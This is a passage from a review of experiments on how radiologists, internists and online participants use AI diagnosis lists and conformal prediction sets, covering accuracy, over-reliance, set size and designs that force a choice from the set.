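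The two clinicians made 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report only that the guidance helped the clinicians identify some conditions correctly and did not help with a minority of others. They acknowledge that reliable conclusions need a much larger study.

In most of the tests, language models simulated the doctors. The lists flagged eight of the nine collapsed lungs in the test images, but both simulated doctors rejected all eight after reading the arguments for and against. A radiologist might well have caught them, but the result is a reason to check whether arguments against each label, which are meant to prevent over-reliance, also lead people to reject correct advice.

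### Radiologists given one diagnosis or five

Larger experiments have given doctors lists of diagnoses from language models. Nobody calibrated these lists, so they have no coverage target, and a longer list doesn't signal more uncertainty. But the experiments can still show what doctors do when alternatives appear below the AI's preferred answer.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, but the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis instead of choosing from the quiz's options.

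The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and the others to see output from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in one of three formats. A group of 24 saw an answer with little or no explanation, 30 saw the five most likely diagnoses, ranked, with a short justification for each, and 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

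| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 15 | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 13 by first item, 16 by whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

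The agreement columns give ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report results separately for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the ranked list, agreement means that the doctor gave the same diagnosis as the first item.

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Comparing the ranked list with the plain answer is the best way to judge whether seeing alternatives helps, and accuracy was 2.5 points lower with the list. Given the size of the groups, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 points lower to 4 points higher.

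The list group also had worse advice, because GPT-4's first choice was right in 13 cases when it produced a list, compared with 15 when it gave a plain answer. In three more cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. It was never third, fourth or fifth, so a list of two would have included the right diagnosis just as often, with three fewer wrong ones to consider per case. Any top-k list has this weakness, because someone has to choose k without knowing how hard the next case will be.

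To make the comparison fairer, Spitzer and colleagues looked separately at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. There were eight such cases, judging by the percentages. Radiologists correctly diagnosed 95.8% of them with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI. These high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all eight. So when GPT-4 was right in every format, seeing four wrong diagnoses next to the right one did not visibly reduce the radiologists' accuracy.

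When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw five diagnoses agreed with that choice at least twice as often as those who saw only one, although one would hope that seeing alternatives would make them less likely to agree.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diagnoses makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. They cite research by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, and argue that longer lists create a stronger illusion of completeness. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why doctors agreed with the first item in particular, since those who believed the list was complete could still have chosen any of the other four. A simpler explanation is that many radiologists treated the first diagnosis as the AI's answer and the rest as secondary. If so, an unordered prediction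 set might keep doctors from copying the first item, but they would lose the information in the ranking.

Spitzer and colleagues didn't collect a first answer from the radiologists, so the 63–80% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone and doesn't measure automation bias. GPT-4 was also wrong in different cases in different formats. If its extra mistakes in the list format were ones that radiologists often make themselves, agreement would be high even if nobody had been influenced. It would be useful to check how often the control group gave the same wrong diagnoses.

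One of their analyses adjusts for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. But the adjustment seems to count a list as correct if the true diagnosis is anywhere on it. That would include the three cases in which the true diagnosis was ranked second, where a doctor who trusted the ranking would choose the wrong diagnosis.

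Even radiologists reading cases in their own subspecialty showed no clear benefit from the list. Their accuracy was 3.7 points higher with the list than without AI, a difference that could easily be chance, but 13.0 points higher with step-by-step reasoning. The groups nevertheless rated the AI's help as similarly useful, so doctors' opinions of a display may be a poor guide to whether it improves their diagnoses.

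GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, even though the experiment ran in late 2025 with a version from early 2024. Spitzer and colleagues think lists could work better with more accurate models. Such models would give doctors fewer wrong first items to follow, but wouldn't make doctors any better at spotting the wrong ones that remain.

### Doctors revising their own lists

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google had trained further on medical material. Most of the researchers worked at Google. Twenty US internal medicine specialists, with a median of nine years' experience, worked through 302 published case reports known for their difficulty, each with a confirmed final diagnosis. The doctors gave a list of possible diagnoses instead of just one, both before and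 after seeing AMIE's suggestions.

Two doctors with similar experience read each case. Each first wrote down three to ten possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using internet search and reference works. One of the two could also use AMIE. That doctor could start with a suggested question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them, then ask more questions. Specialists who didn't know where each list came from judged whether it contained the final diagnosis.

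| Lists containing the final diagnosis (of 302) | Search | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Before help | 109 (36%) | 94 (31%) |
| Gained it with help | 37 | 73 |
| Lost it with help | 12 | 11 |
| After help | 134 (44%) | 156 (52%) |

AMIE helped doctors think of the right diagnosis about twice as often as search did. But it was hardly better than search at helping them put that diagnosis first. They did so in 15.9% of cases before getting help, 24.3% with search and 25.2% with AMIE. Much of AMIE's advantage came from diagnoses further down the list.

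Doctors using AMIE also wrote longer lists, which have more chances to include the correct diagnosis. The median length was six diagnoses without help, seven with search and eight with AMIE. A longer list is still useful if the next step is to choose tests, because doctors can't test for a disease they haven't thought of. It is less useful if they have to start treatment immediately.

The doctors could have gained more from AMIE. Its own ten-item lists contained the final diagnosis in 177 cases, 21 more than the doctors' lists did after they used it. If AMIE gave the doctors the same suggestions it produced alone, they must have left the right diagnosis off their lists at least 21 times. The researchers found in interviews that doctors tended to stick to their original lists, which the two-step design may have encouraged. Doctors also said that AMIE should be able to show when its suggestions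 were uncertain, since that would probably have affected how much they trusted them.

The doctors showed little sign of over-relying on AMIE. Its lists omitted the final diagnosis in about 41% of cases, so the doctors had many opportunities to be misled by it. Yet of the 94 doctors' lists that initially included the right diagnosis, only 11 (12%) lost it, compared with 11% for search. The counts don't show whether AMIE had omitted the diagnosis in those 11 cases, so some of the losses may have had other causes.

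However, the task made over-reliance hard to see. A doctor whose six diagnoses included the right one could add four wrong suggestions from AMIE, and the list would still count as correct. Spitzer's radiologists had to choose one diagnosis, so accepting a wrong suggestion meant giving a wrong answer. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. In a clinic, listing the right diagnosis in eighth place helps little if the doctor orders tests only for the first three.

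### Accuracy and over-reliance need different experiments

Average accuracy combines several effects of showing doctors a prediction set. Suppose a model's top label is right in 75 of 100 cases and its prediction set contains the right diagnosis in 90. In the 15 cases where only the set includes the right diagnosis, doctors who see the set should do better than doctors who see only the top label. In the 75 cases where the top label is right, the set's extra labels could distract doctors. In the other 10, neither includes the right diagnosis, and accuracy depends on whether doctors consider diagnoses the model didn't list.

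If doctors correctly diagnose 10 more of the 15 cases but 4 fewer of the 75 and 2 fewer of the 10, the set improves accuracy by 4 points even though doctors catch fewer of the AI's misses. Folgado and colleagues' results could hide a pattern like this. The eight matched cases from Spitzer and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about distraction, but the list omitted the correct diagnosis for only four patients in their trial, too few to show how doctors generally behave when this happens.

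Over-reliance is harder to study when prediction sets are more accurate, because fewer sets omit the correct diagnosis. At 90% coverage, an experiment with 20 cases will contain about two such misses. Testing 62 cardiologists would produce 124 readings of those misses, but all of the same two ECGs, so the result might depend on some peculiarity of one trace. Collecting 20 different misses would take about 200 cases, which is a lot to ask of busy specialists.

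Researchers can instead add misses on purpose, as Taib and colleagues did when they included 28 AI errors among 60 mammograms. But sets that miss the correct diagnosis in nearly half the cases don't have 90% coverage, so it would be false to tell doctors that they do. Doctors who notice the errors will also probably become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. It is therefore difficult for one short experiment to collect enough misses and also test how doctors respond to the real guarantee.

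Asking doctors for their own answer first, as McDuff and colleagues did, may also change how they respond to the AI. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues in which family doctors became more accurate when they saw suggested diagnoses before forming their own, but hardly improved when the suggestions came afterwards. Doctors who have already committed to an answer may resist bad suggestions as well as good ones. An experiment that asks for a first answer could therefore find less over-reliance than would occur in a clinic where doctors see the AI's list as soon as they open a case.

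## Experiments with the general public: accuracy, set size and reliance

Researchers can collect far more decisions from online participants than from specialists, who have little time to spare. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, 600 online participants gave 42,500 answers and were paid about £1,500 in total. The tasks required only fluent English, so the results show how people in general use real conformal sets and are only indirect evidence about doctors.

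### Conformal sets against lists of three

Each participant did one of three tasks. Some named an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle, after seeing the picture for 0.22 seconds. Others chose the emotion that best fitted a Reddit comment. The rest classified a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as a politician or a company. The object and name tasks each had 20 possible answers, and the emotion task had 10.

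For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to work without help, 50 to see the model's top three labels and 50 to see a conformal set. To match the coverage of the lists and sets, they set α to the rate at which the top-three lists missed the true label in the calibration cases. The coverage figure appeared next to every list or set. Neither display showed a ranking of the labels or their individual probabilities.

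| Task | Model's first choice right | Top-3 lists containing the truth | Sets containing the truth | Average set size | Accuracy gain, sets over lists (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists in all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists, a difference of about two correct answers in 50. The difference between sets and no help was larger, with d between 0.8 and 1.0. Top-3 lists clearly beat no help for emotions and names, but not for objects.

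Prediction sets made people faster at the names task (d = 0.9 against each of the other groups), but made no clear difference to their speed on the objects or emotions tasks.

The researchers registered these comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. They afterwards replaced a Twitter dataset that contained many non-English tweets with the Wikipedia one, and switched to a simpler statistical test. They also tested only for an advantage of sets. Testing for a disadvantage as well would roughly double the p-values, but those for all three differences between sets and lists should still stay below the usual 0.05 threshold.

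It is less clear why the sets helped. They were shorter than the lists on average, and their length indicated the model's uncertainty. Cresswell and colleagues credit both features but did not test them separately. An experiment could do so by adding a "sure" or "unsure" label to the top-3 lists. If people then did as well with the lists as with the sets, the uncertainty information would matter more than the shorter length.

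A third difference is that a singleton reveals the model's first choice, while an unranked list of three never does. No group in the trial saw a single answer for every case, although sets would replace single answers in many clinics. For emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than the people it helped. Someone who copied its first choice for every emotion would have scored 67%, compared with 59% for people with sets. For objects, even people without help were more accurate than the model. So conformal sets were better than unranked lists of three, but they may not be better than a single answer.

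### Singletons and longer sets

Accuracy was highest on singletons and fell as the sets got longer. Part of this fall came from the difficulty of the cases, since people working without help also did worse on cases where the model produced long sets. But the advantage of having a conformal set was also greatest on singletons.

To vary length more directly, the researchers gave another 50 people longer sets for the emotions task. They kept the model and target coverage the same but used worse settings for the conformal procedure. The average set size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People were about equally accurate under both settings when the sets were the same length, but the new settings produced fewer single-label sets, on which people did best.

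This is weak evidence that longer sets cause more mistakes. Based on the published standard errors, the effect of the longer sets could range from a loss of about 5.7 points to a gain of 1.3. The researchers did not preregister this comparison or their other analyses of set size.

In a second follow-up, on the objects task, Cresswell and colleagues compared their main model with one whose first choice was right only 61.1% of the time. The better model helped people with conformal sets greatly and people with top-3 lists much less. It produced more singletons, while the top-3 lists stayed the same length. Improving the model may therefore help people who see sets more than refining how the sets look.

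### How often people chose from the set

Cresswell and colleagues found that people chose their answer from a conformal set at a rate close to the stated coverage, and from a top-3 list slightly more often. The researchers suggest that the varying size of conformal sets may help people see when to trust them.

| Task | Stated coverage | Lists: contained the truth | Lists: adoption rate | Sets: contained the truth | Sets: adoption rate |
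|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 95.0% | 97% | 94.1% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94.4% | 94% | 91.8% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 98.3% | 99% | 98.2% | 99% |

The contrast between lists and sets nearly disappears when we use actual rather than stated coverage. For emotions, the top-3 lists contained the correct answer in 94.4% of the test cases, and people chose from them 94% of the time. For names, the adoption rate was 99% for both lists and sets. A difference remains only in the objects task, where adoption exceeded coverage by two points for lists and one point for sets.

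Even an adoption rate that exactly matches coverage would not show that people rejected the right sets. Suppose 920 of 1,000 sets contain the truth, and people answer from outside the set 80 times, so coverage and adoption are both 92%. If the 80 sets they reject are the 80 that omit the truth, nobody has followed a misleading set. But if people reject sets at random, only about 6 of the 80 they reject will omit the truth. They will have followed the other 74 misleading sets and rejected 74 sets that contained the truth.

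It is also unclear why adoption should match coverage. Someone who has no idea of the answer should always choose from a set with 92% coverage, just as someone betting on a coin that lands heads 92% of the time should always bet on heads. Choosing an answer outside the set makes sense only with good evidence against the set. But people often match their choices to the odds, betting on heads about 92% of the time, and participants in this trial could read the odds next to each set ("There is a 92% probability the answer is one of"). This habit alone could bring adoption close to coverage, even if participants could not tell which sets omitted the correct answer.

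In the emotion task, people shown prediction sets made most of their mistakes when the set included the right answer. They were wrong in about 41% of cases, but the sets omitted the right answer in only about 8%, so in at least about 33% of cases they gave a wrong answer when the right one was in the set.

Some people seemed to defer to the model when they shouldn't have. The model was poor at recognising certain objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these than people working alone.

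### A thousand possible labels

Conformal sets were less helpful in a larger labelling task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 US adults to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels that they could search by keyword or browse in a category tree. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. The set listed the most likely labels first but did not show probabilities.

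For each person, 12 of the 16 photographs were unlike the model's training data, because the researchers had heavily blurred them or added artificial snow or frost. This difference breaks the exchangeability assumption. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the photographs by difficulty for the model and by whether their prediction sets were relatively short or long.

| Photographs | Average set size | Truth shown by top-1 / top-10 / set | Accuracy, top-1 | Accuracy, top-10 | Accuracy, set |
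|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 40% / 100% / 90% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Degraded, easy | 5 (shorter), 28 (longer) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Degraded, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 0% / 60% / 90% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Degraded, hard, longer sets | 91 | 10% / 20% / 90% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets gave no advantage on easy photographs. When these photographs were degraded, all three displays always included the correct label, but people shown sets were the least accurate. This could be because they often had more labels to read, or because they were the only assisted group that did not see the model's probabilities.

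The most encouraging result for sets comes from hard, normal photographs with shorter sets. These sets were about as long as the top-10 lists and contained the correct label slightly less often, but accuracy was almost 10 points higher with the sets than with the lists. However, the uncertainty intervals overlap, and there were only ten such photographs. For hard, normal photographs with longer sets, which averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with sets was only 52.8%.

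On hard, degraded photographs, people with sets did better than people with either of the other displays. When the sets were shorter, people with sets also did much better than people without help (23.6%). When the sets were longer, people with sets did about the same as people without help (52.2%).

Much of this advantage came from how often the displays contained the correct label. Across all the degraded images from which the researchers drew their sample, top-10 lists contained it about 70% of the time and conformal sets about 80%. For the 40 degraded images that participants could see, the figures were 70% and 95%. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much conformal sets would help with a random selection of such images.

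Across all 16 photographs, accuracy averaged 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. But this ranking depends on the share of photographs that were degraded. On normal photographs, people scored 73% with sets, 74% with one label and 76% with ten. On degraded ones, they scored 63% with sets and 59% with either one label or ten. If only a tenth of the photographs had been degraded, overall accuracy would have been about 72% with sets, 72.5% with one label and 74% with ten.

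Zhang and colleagues also checked coverage by set size on 25,000 normal images. Sets with at most one label contained the correct label 96.1% of the time, so the misses were not concentrated among single-label sets, though another model's might be.

### How people used the sets and what they would pay

Zhang and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies. Of those shown prediction sets, about 39% said they looked at the AI's labels first, then judged them for themselves. About 23% formed their own idea first and then checked it against the set, a strategy that Hullman and colleagues model. Another 10% used the set only when they couldn't tell what the picture showed, and about 1% relied entirely on their own judgement.

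Some people used the set as a ranked list. Half of the 26 set users who said they trusted the AI focused on the labels at the top, and many of the radiologists in Spitzer's study may have done the same.

Participants who were shown prediction sets also used them heavily. For the four normal photographs, 90% of them took every answer from the set. For the 12 degraded photographs, 48% did so, compared with 25% of people shown top-10 lists and 3% of people shown one label. However, because sets could contain as many as 91 labels, a high adoption rate is weak evidence of trust.

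Participants who saw prediction sets gained the most from their display but did not value it more highly than the other groups did. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked participants how much they would pay to keep the same display for another 16 photographs. The averages were $1.84 for ten labels, $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for one label, which are too close to rank. Compared with people who had no help, participants had earned about $0.98 more in bonuses with sets, $0.88 more with ten labels and $0.86 more with one label.

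Participants offered to pay roughly twice what the help had earned them. They may also have valued having to search less, so this wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### Why the two experiments differ

The number of possible labels is probably the main reason. With 10 or 20 possible labels, the conformal sets in the main trial by Cresswell and colleagues averaged at most 2.5 labels, and people could compare the options quickly. With 1,000, a set may have to be very long to reach 95% coverage on a hard image, and searching it for the right label takes work.

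The studies also compared sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues used unranked lists of three labels, which hid the model's top label and its probability, whereas Zhang and colleagues used displays that showed both. A singleton contains the same label as a top-1 display, so the large benefit that Cresswell and colleagues found for singletons could shrink or vanish if sets were compared with single answers.

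Practice may also have affected the results. Cresswell and colleagues gave everyone 20 practice cases and showed the correct answer after every practice and test case, so participants had at least 70 chances to learn how reliable the sets were. In the other experiment, people labelled only 16 photographs after a practice page.

### When the set omits the answer

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) is a small early study that directly tested how people respond to misleading sets. It first compared sets with single answers by asking 30 online participants to label the same 18 photographs, drawn from a dataset with 100 categories. Half saw the model's top label and half saw a conformal set with a 90% coverage target. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but average trust in the model was 8.0 out of 10 with sets and 5.9 with single answers.

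The researchers picked the 18 photographs by hand and deliberately included six where the top label was wrong but the set contained the correct one. The group shown sets therefore had better advice for a third of the photographs, but still did no better overall. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that with 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Cresswell and colleagues instead argue that hand-picked photographs are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies. The study is also easy to misquote because its abstract reports that sets improved team performance. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites it as showing that sets can make people more accurate, although accuracy in the direct comparison was identical.

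In a second experiment, Babbar and colleagues gave 60 people 15 other photographs. For three of these, the conformal sets contained only wrong labels. For example, the set for a photograph of a forest was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. People who saw these sets chose one of the wrong labels in them 93% of the time. The other group saw a message that the model was uncertain and the decision was theirs. The published averages imply that this group answered roughly 28% correctly on the three photographs, compared with at most 7% for people who saw the misleading sets.

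On the 12 photographs whose sets contained the correct label, almost every answer also came from the set. So people answered from outside the set only slightly more often when it lacked the correct label. Three hand-picked photographs can't establish a general rate of over-reliance, and choosing "willow tree" for a forest is an understandable mistake. But the overall share of answers that came from the set would not have revealed the problem.

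The experiment by Zhang and colleagues also shows how much a list can mislead people when it omits the correct label. For the hard, degraded photographs with longer sets, the top-10 list omitted the correct label for eight of the ten images, and people who saw it scored 30.1%, 22 percentage points below people without help. The single label was wrong for nine of the ten, but people who saw it scored 40.9%. This fits the suggestion by Spitzer and colleagues that a longer list seems more complete. People with a single label also explored the tree of categories more often. The conformal sets avoided this harm because they were long enough to include the correct label for nine of the ten images.

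### Newer studies

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the two large experiments. Recent papers tend to reuse older data or cite the same few studies. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tests a method for deciding when to disclose information on answers collected earlier from online participants who saw sets of 1 to 16 labels. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that sets help people, and notes a gap between progress on the methods and their practical impact.

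Most of the new experiments address different questions. Cresswell et al. found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that sets can help some groups more than others. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that people did better in a wildfire game when an AI limited which actions they could choose.

Cresswell and colleagues left open whether people benefit from a signal of uncertainty on its own, and two studies of probabilities help with this question. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved their accuracy by 20%. A signal of uncertainty can therefore help without a list of labels. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that calibrated probabilities brought people's decisions closer to the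 model's predictions only when the displayed numbers were also adjusted for the way people tend to misjudge probabilities.

### What may carry over to clinicians

Zhang and colleagues used photographs because physicians are hard to recruit, not because labelling photographs resembles diagnosis. Jessica Hullman (2024) explains this choice in *conformal prediction and people*, a blog post about the experiment from her lab, and says she would have preferred a medical task.

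The effect of the number of labels probably carries over to clinical systems. A skin or chest X-ray system with 10 or 20 possible diagnoses is closer to the tasks of Cresswell and colleagues, if its sets are as short. A system covering all of internal medicine is closer to the task with 1,000 labels, and its sets could be too long to help with the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

Long sets should be less of a problem for experts. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. An expert verifier always recognises the true label if the set contains it, so only coverage matters. A random guesser picks any label in the set, so accuracy also falls as the set gets longer. For the hard, normal photographs in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, sets of 8 labels and sets of 51 both contained the true label 90% of the time. A verifier would have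 scored 90% with either, and a guesser roughly 11% with the shorter sets and 2% with the longer ones. The real participants scored 74% and 53%, closer to the verifier in both cases.

Specialists working in their own field should be closer still. In the matched cases from Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, four wrong diagnoses alongside the right one did not visibly distract the radiologists. A junior doctor, or a specialist reading an unfamiliar kind of image, may behave more like the guesser.

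Expertise may not protect doctors from being misled by a set that omits the correct diagnosis. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists agreed with GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when it headed a list than when it appeared alone, although GPT-4 got different cases wrong in the two conditions. Lists without the correct answer also misled online participants more than single wrong answers did. Finding this pattern in such different tasks and people makes a shared tendency more plausible, but neither experiment showed doctors real conformal sets that had missed the diagnosis.

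The close match between adoption and coverage is much less likely to carry over to clinical practice. Cresswell and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never learn what became of a patient sent home. Doctors also know that some diseases are far rarer than others, while every label in the experiment was equally common. This knowledge might help a doctor dismiss an unlikely diagnosis in a set, or lead her to dismiss a rare disease that the patient has.

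The two experiments also did not test whether prediction sets make people more cautious, because all errors were equally serious and participants could not ask for another photograph. Experiments of this kind would not detect it if a set led a doctor to order a biopsy without changing her diagnosis.

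## Requiring people to choose from the set, or to answer first

In most of the experiments so far, people could ignore the prediction set, but they were poor at telling when they should. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed requiring the expert to choose a label from the set, so that she doesn't have to decide whether to trust the system.

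A clinician who must choose from the set is always wrong when it omits the correct answer, so her accuracy is the coverage multiplied by the share of cases she gets right when the set contains that answer.

### Finding the best coverage level

Sets with higher coverage omit the correct answer less often, but they are longer and harder to choose from. Straitouri and colleagues therefore choose the coverage that gives the expert the highest estimated accuracy, rather than fixing it at 90% or 95% in advance. The number of possible cut-offs equals the number of calibration cases, so a computer can estimate the expert's accuracy under each one.

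To make this estimate, they need to predict how well the expert would choose from sets she has never seen. They start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often experts working alone give each label to cases of each true type. They then assume that removing some labels doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and a doctor working alone names the correct one 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, whichever one the patient has. If a set contains the true diagnosis and one other, she should choose correctly in 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or 87.5%, of cases.

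The table continues this example with invented coverage levels. For simplicity, all sets at a given level have the same length.

| Coverage | Labels in each set | Right when the set contains the truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 100% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 2 | 87.5% | 83.1% |
| 99% | 3 | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 4 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

At 80% coverage the model makes every decision, and at 100% the doctor gets no help from it. The search would select 95%, where the model rules out two of the four diagnoses and the doctor chooses between the remaining two.

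A more skilled doctor should get longer sets, because each extra label lowers her accuracy less. Straitouri and colleagues saw this in simulations. The design also seems to protect experts from a bad model. In one simulation, an expert who was right 90% of the time alone was still right 90% of the time when using a classifier that was right only 30% of the time.

The researchers also ran a test based on 10,000 photographs in ten categories, each already labelled by about 50 people. A simulated expert with those people's average labelling habits was right 94.7% of the time alone and about 99% of the time with sets from any of three classifiers, whose own accuracy ranged from 92.8% to 96.4%. Top-k lists raised the expert's accuracy to between 96.7% and 98.0%. No real person used the system, so these figures depend on the assumption about relative odds. When the researchers changed the simulation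 so that shortening a list didn't help the expert choose, the sets still improved the expert's accuracy, because many contained only the right label and so the classifier had already made the decision.

### Forced choice tested on people

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared requiring people to choose from the prediction set with allowing them to choose an answer outside it. The 2,751 participants, recruited online, gave 194,407 answers about noisy photographs of 16 kinds of thing, such as chairs, clocks and bears. The paper calls them experts, but they had no special expertise. Working alone, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

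In the strict version, people could choose only from the labels in a real conformal set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any label outside the set. People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level that produced competitive results. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the size of the gap.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by counting answers in the lenient version. People gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right label more often than they found the right label when the set omitted it. This comparison overstates the harm of letting people answer outside the set, because some of the wrong answers were other labels in the set, which people could also have chosen under the strict version. Comparing accuracy directly between the two versions gives better evidence. Part of the strict version's advantage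 is still automatic, because people cannot answer wrongly when the set contains only the right label.

The result suggests that overruling a set does more harm than good on average. High coverage leaves few cases where overruling can help. At 95% coverage, 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer and 50 don't. Someone who finds the right answer outside 20 of those 50 sets still loses accuracy overall if she also overrules more than 20 of the other 950 (about 2%) from which she would have chosen correctly.

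Doctors may be better at this than the participants were, because a doctor may have information that the classifier lacks. The participants were given the same noisy picture as the classifier. Nobody appears to have compared how doctors perform with the strict and lenient versions.

The experiment also gives better evidence about set size than the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, in which harder cases tended to have longer sets. In this experiment, each picture appeared with every set the procedure could produce for it. When the set included the correct answer, people were more accurate with shorter sets, except on easy pictures, which they almost always got right.

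Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used this pattern to find the best coverage level from people's actual choices instead of a confusion matrix. Someone who picks the right label from a long set would presumably also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it, so one answer gives information about many coverage levels. With 120 calibration cases, about seven well-chosen answers give some information about all 120 levels. People were more accurate with the levels found this way than with the one found by the earlier method.

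### When the system bars the right answer

The main objection to forced choice is that it can stop people from giving a correct answer they would have reached alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

In the example with four diagnoses, sets with 95% coverage omit the true diagnosis for 50 of 1,000 patients. If the doctor alone would be right for 70% of those 50, requiring her to choose from the set makes her misdiagnose 35 patients she would have diagnosed correctly. Correct diagnoses still rise from 700 to about 831, because the sets lead her to the right answer for about 166 other patients. Average accuracy doesn't show whether those gains justify the 35 misdiagnoses. Straitouri and colleagues invoke the principle of "first, do no harm", under which 35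 may be too many.

Nobody can observe how a person would answer both with and without the system in the same situation. The researchers therefore assume that anyone who picks the right label from the full list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, the system causes harm only when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the right label. Researchers can count these cases from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

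That assumption is plausible but impossible to test directly. Experiments can test a weaker one, that people are at least as accurate on average with shorter sets that contain the correct answer. Some people may then switch from right to wrong, as long as at least as many switch from wrong to right. Only people who were wrong without a set can switch from wrong to right, so their number sets an upper limit on harm. In the example, harm would affect at least 3.5% of patients and at most 32%. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the gap between their limits was often large.

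To cap the harm, they use conformal risk control, the method that Banerjee and colleagues used to limit omitted X-ray findings. For each possible cut-off, they count the calibration cases in which the person alone was right and the set omitted the truth. They add one to this count, divide by the number of calibration cases plus one, and accept the cut-off if the result is no higher than the cap. With 99 calibration cases, a 5% cap allows up to four harmed cases and a 1% cap allows none.

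A strict cap on harm lowers accuracy. In the example, a 1% cap rules out 95% coverage, because the expected harm at that level is 3.5%. The doctor would have to use 99% coverage, and her accuracy would fall from 83.1% to 77.0%, which is still better than the 70% she achieves alone.

Straitouri and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations with five classifiers and, for one of these classifiers, in the answers of the 2,751 participants. Every system that shortened the list of options caused some harm, and in the simulations the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% cap on harm. The researchers measured people's accuracy with each system directly, but they had to calculate harm by using unaided answers and their stronger assumption. They did not test the method on medical diagnosis.

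Their cap also counts all mistakes equally, so barring a doctor from diagnosing melanoma is treated the same as barring her from diagnosing a harmless growth. Li and Yu give severe errors more weight. But with a 1% limit and a correction for testing many policies, none of their three medical imaging tests had enough severe cases to certify the result, even if the program had made no errors.

### Leaving out the labels that people confuse

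A standard conformal procedure adds labels in order of probability, so it can't leave out the most likely label and keep the next two. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restriction can make people less accurate than they could be with other sets.

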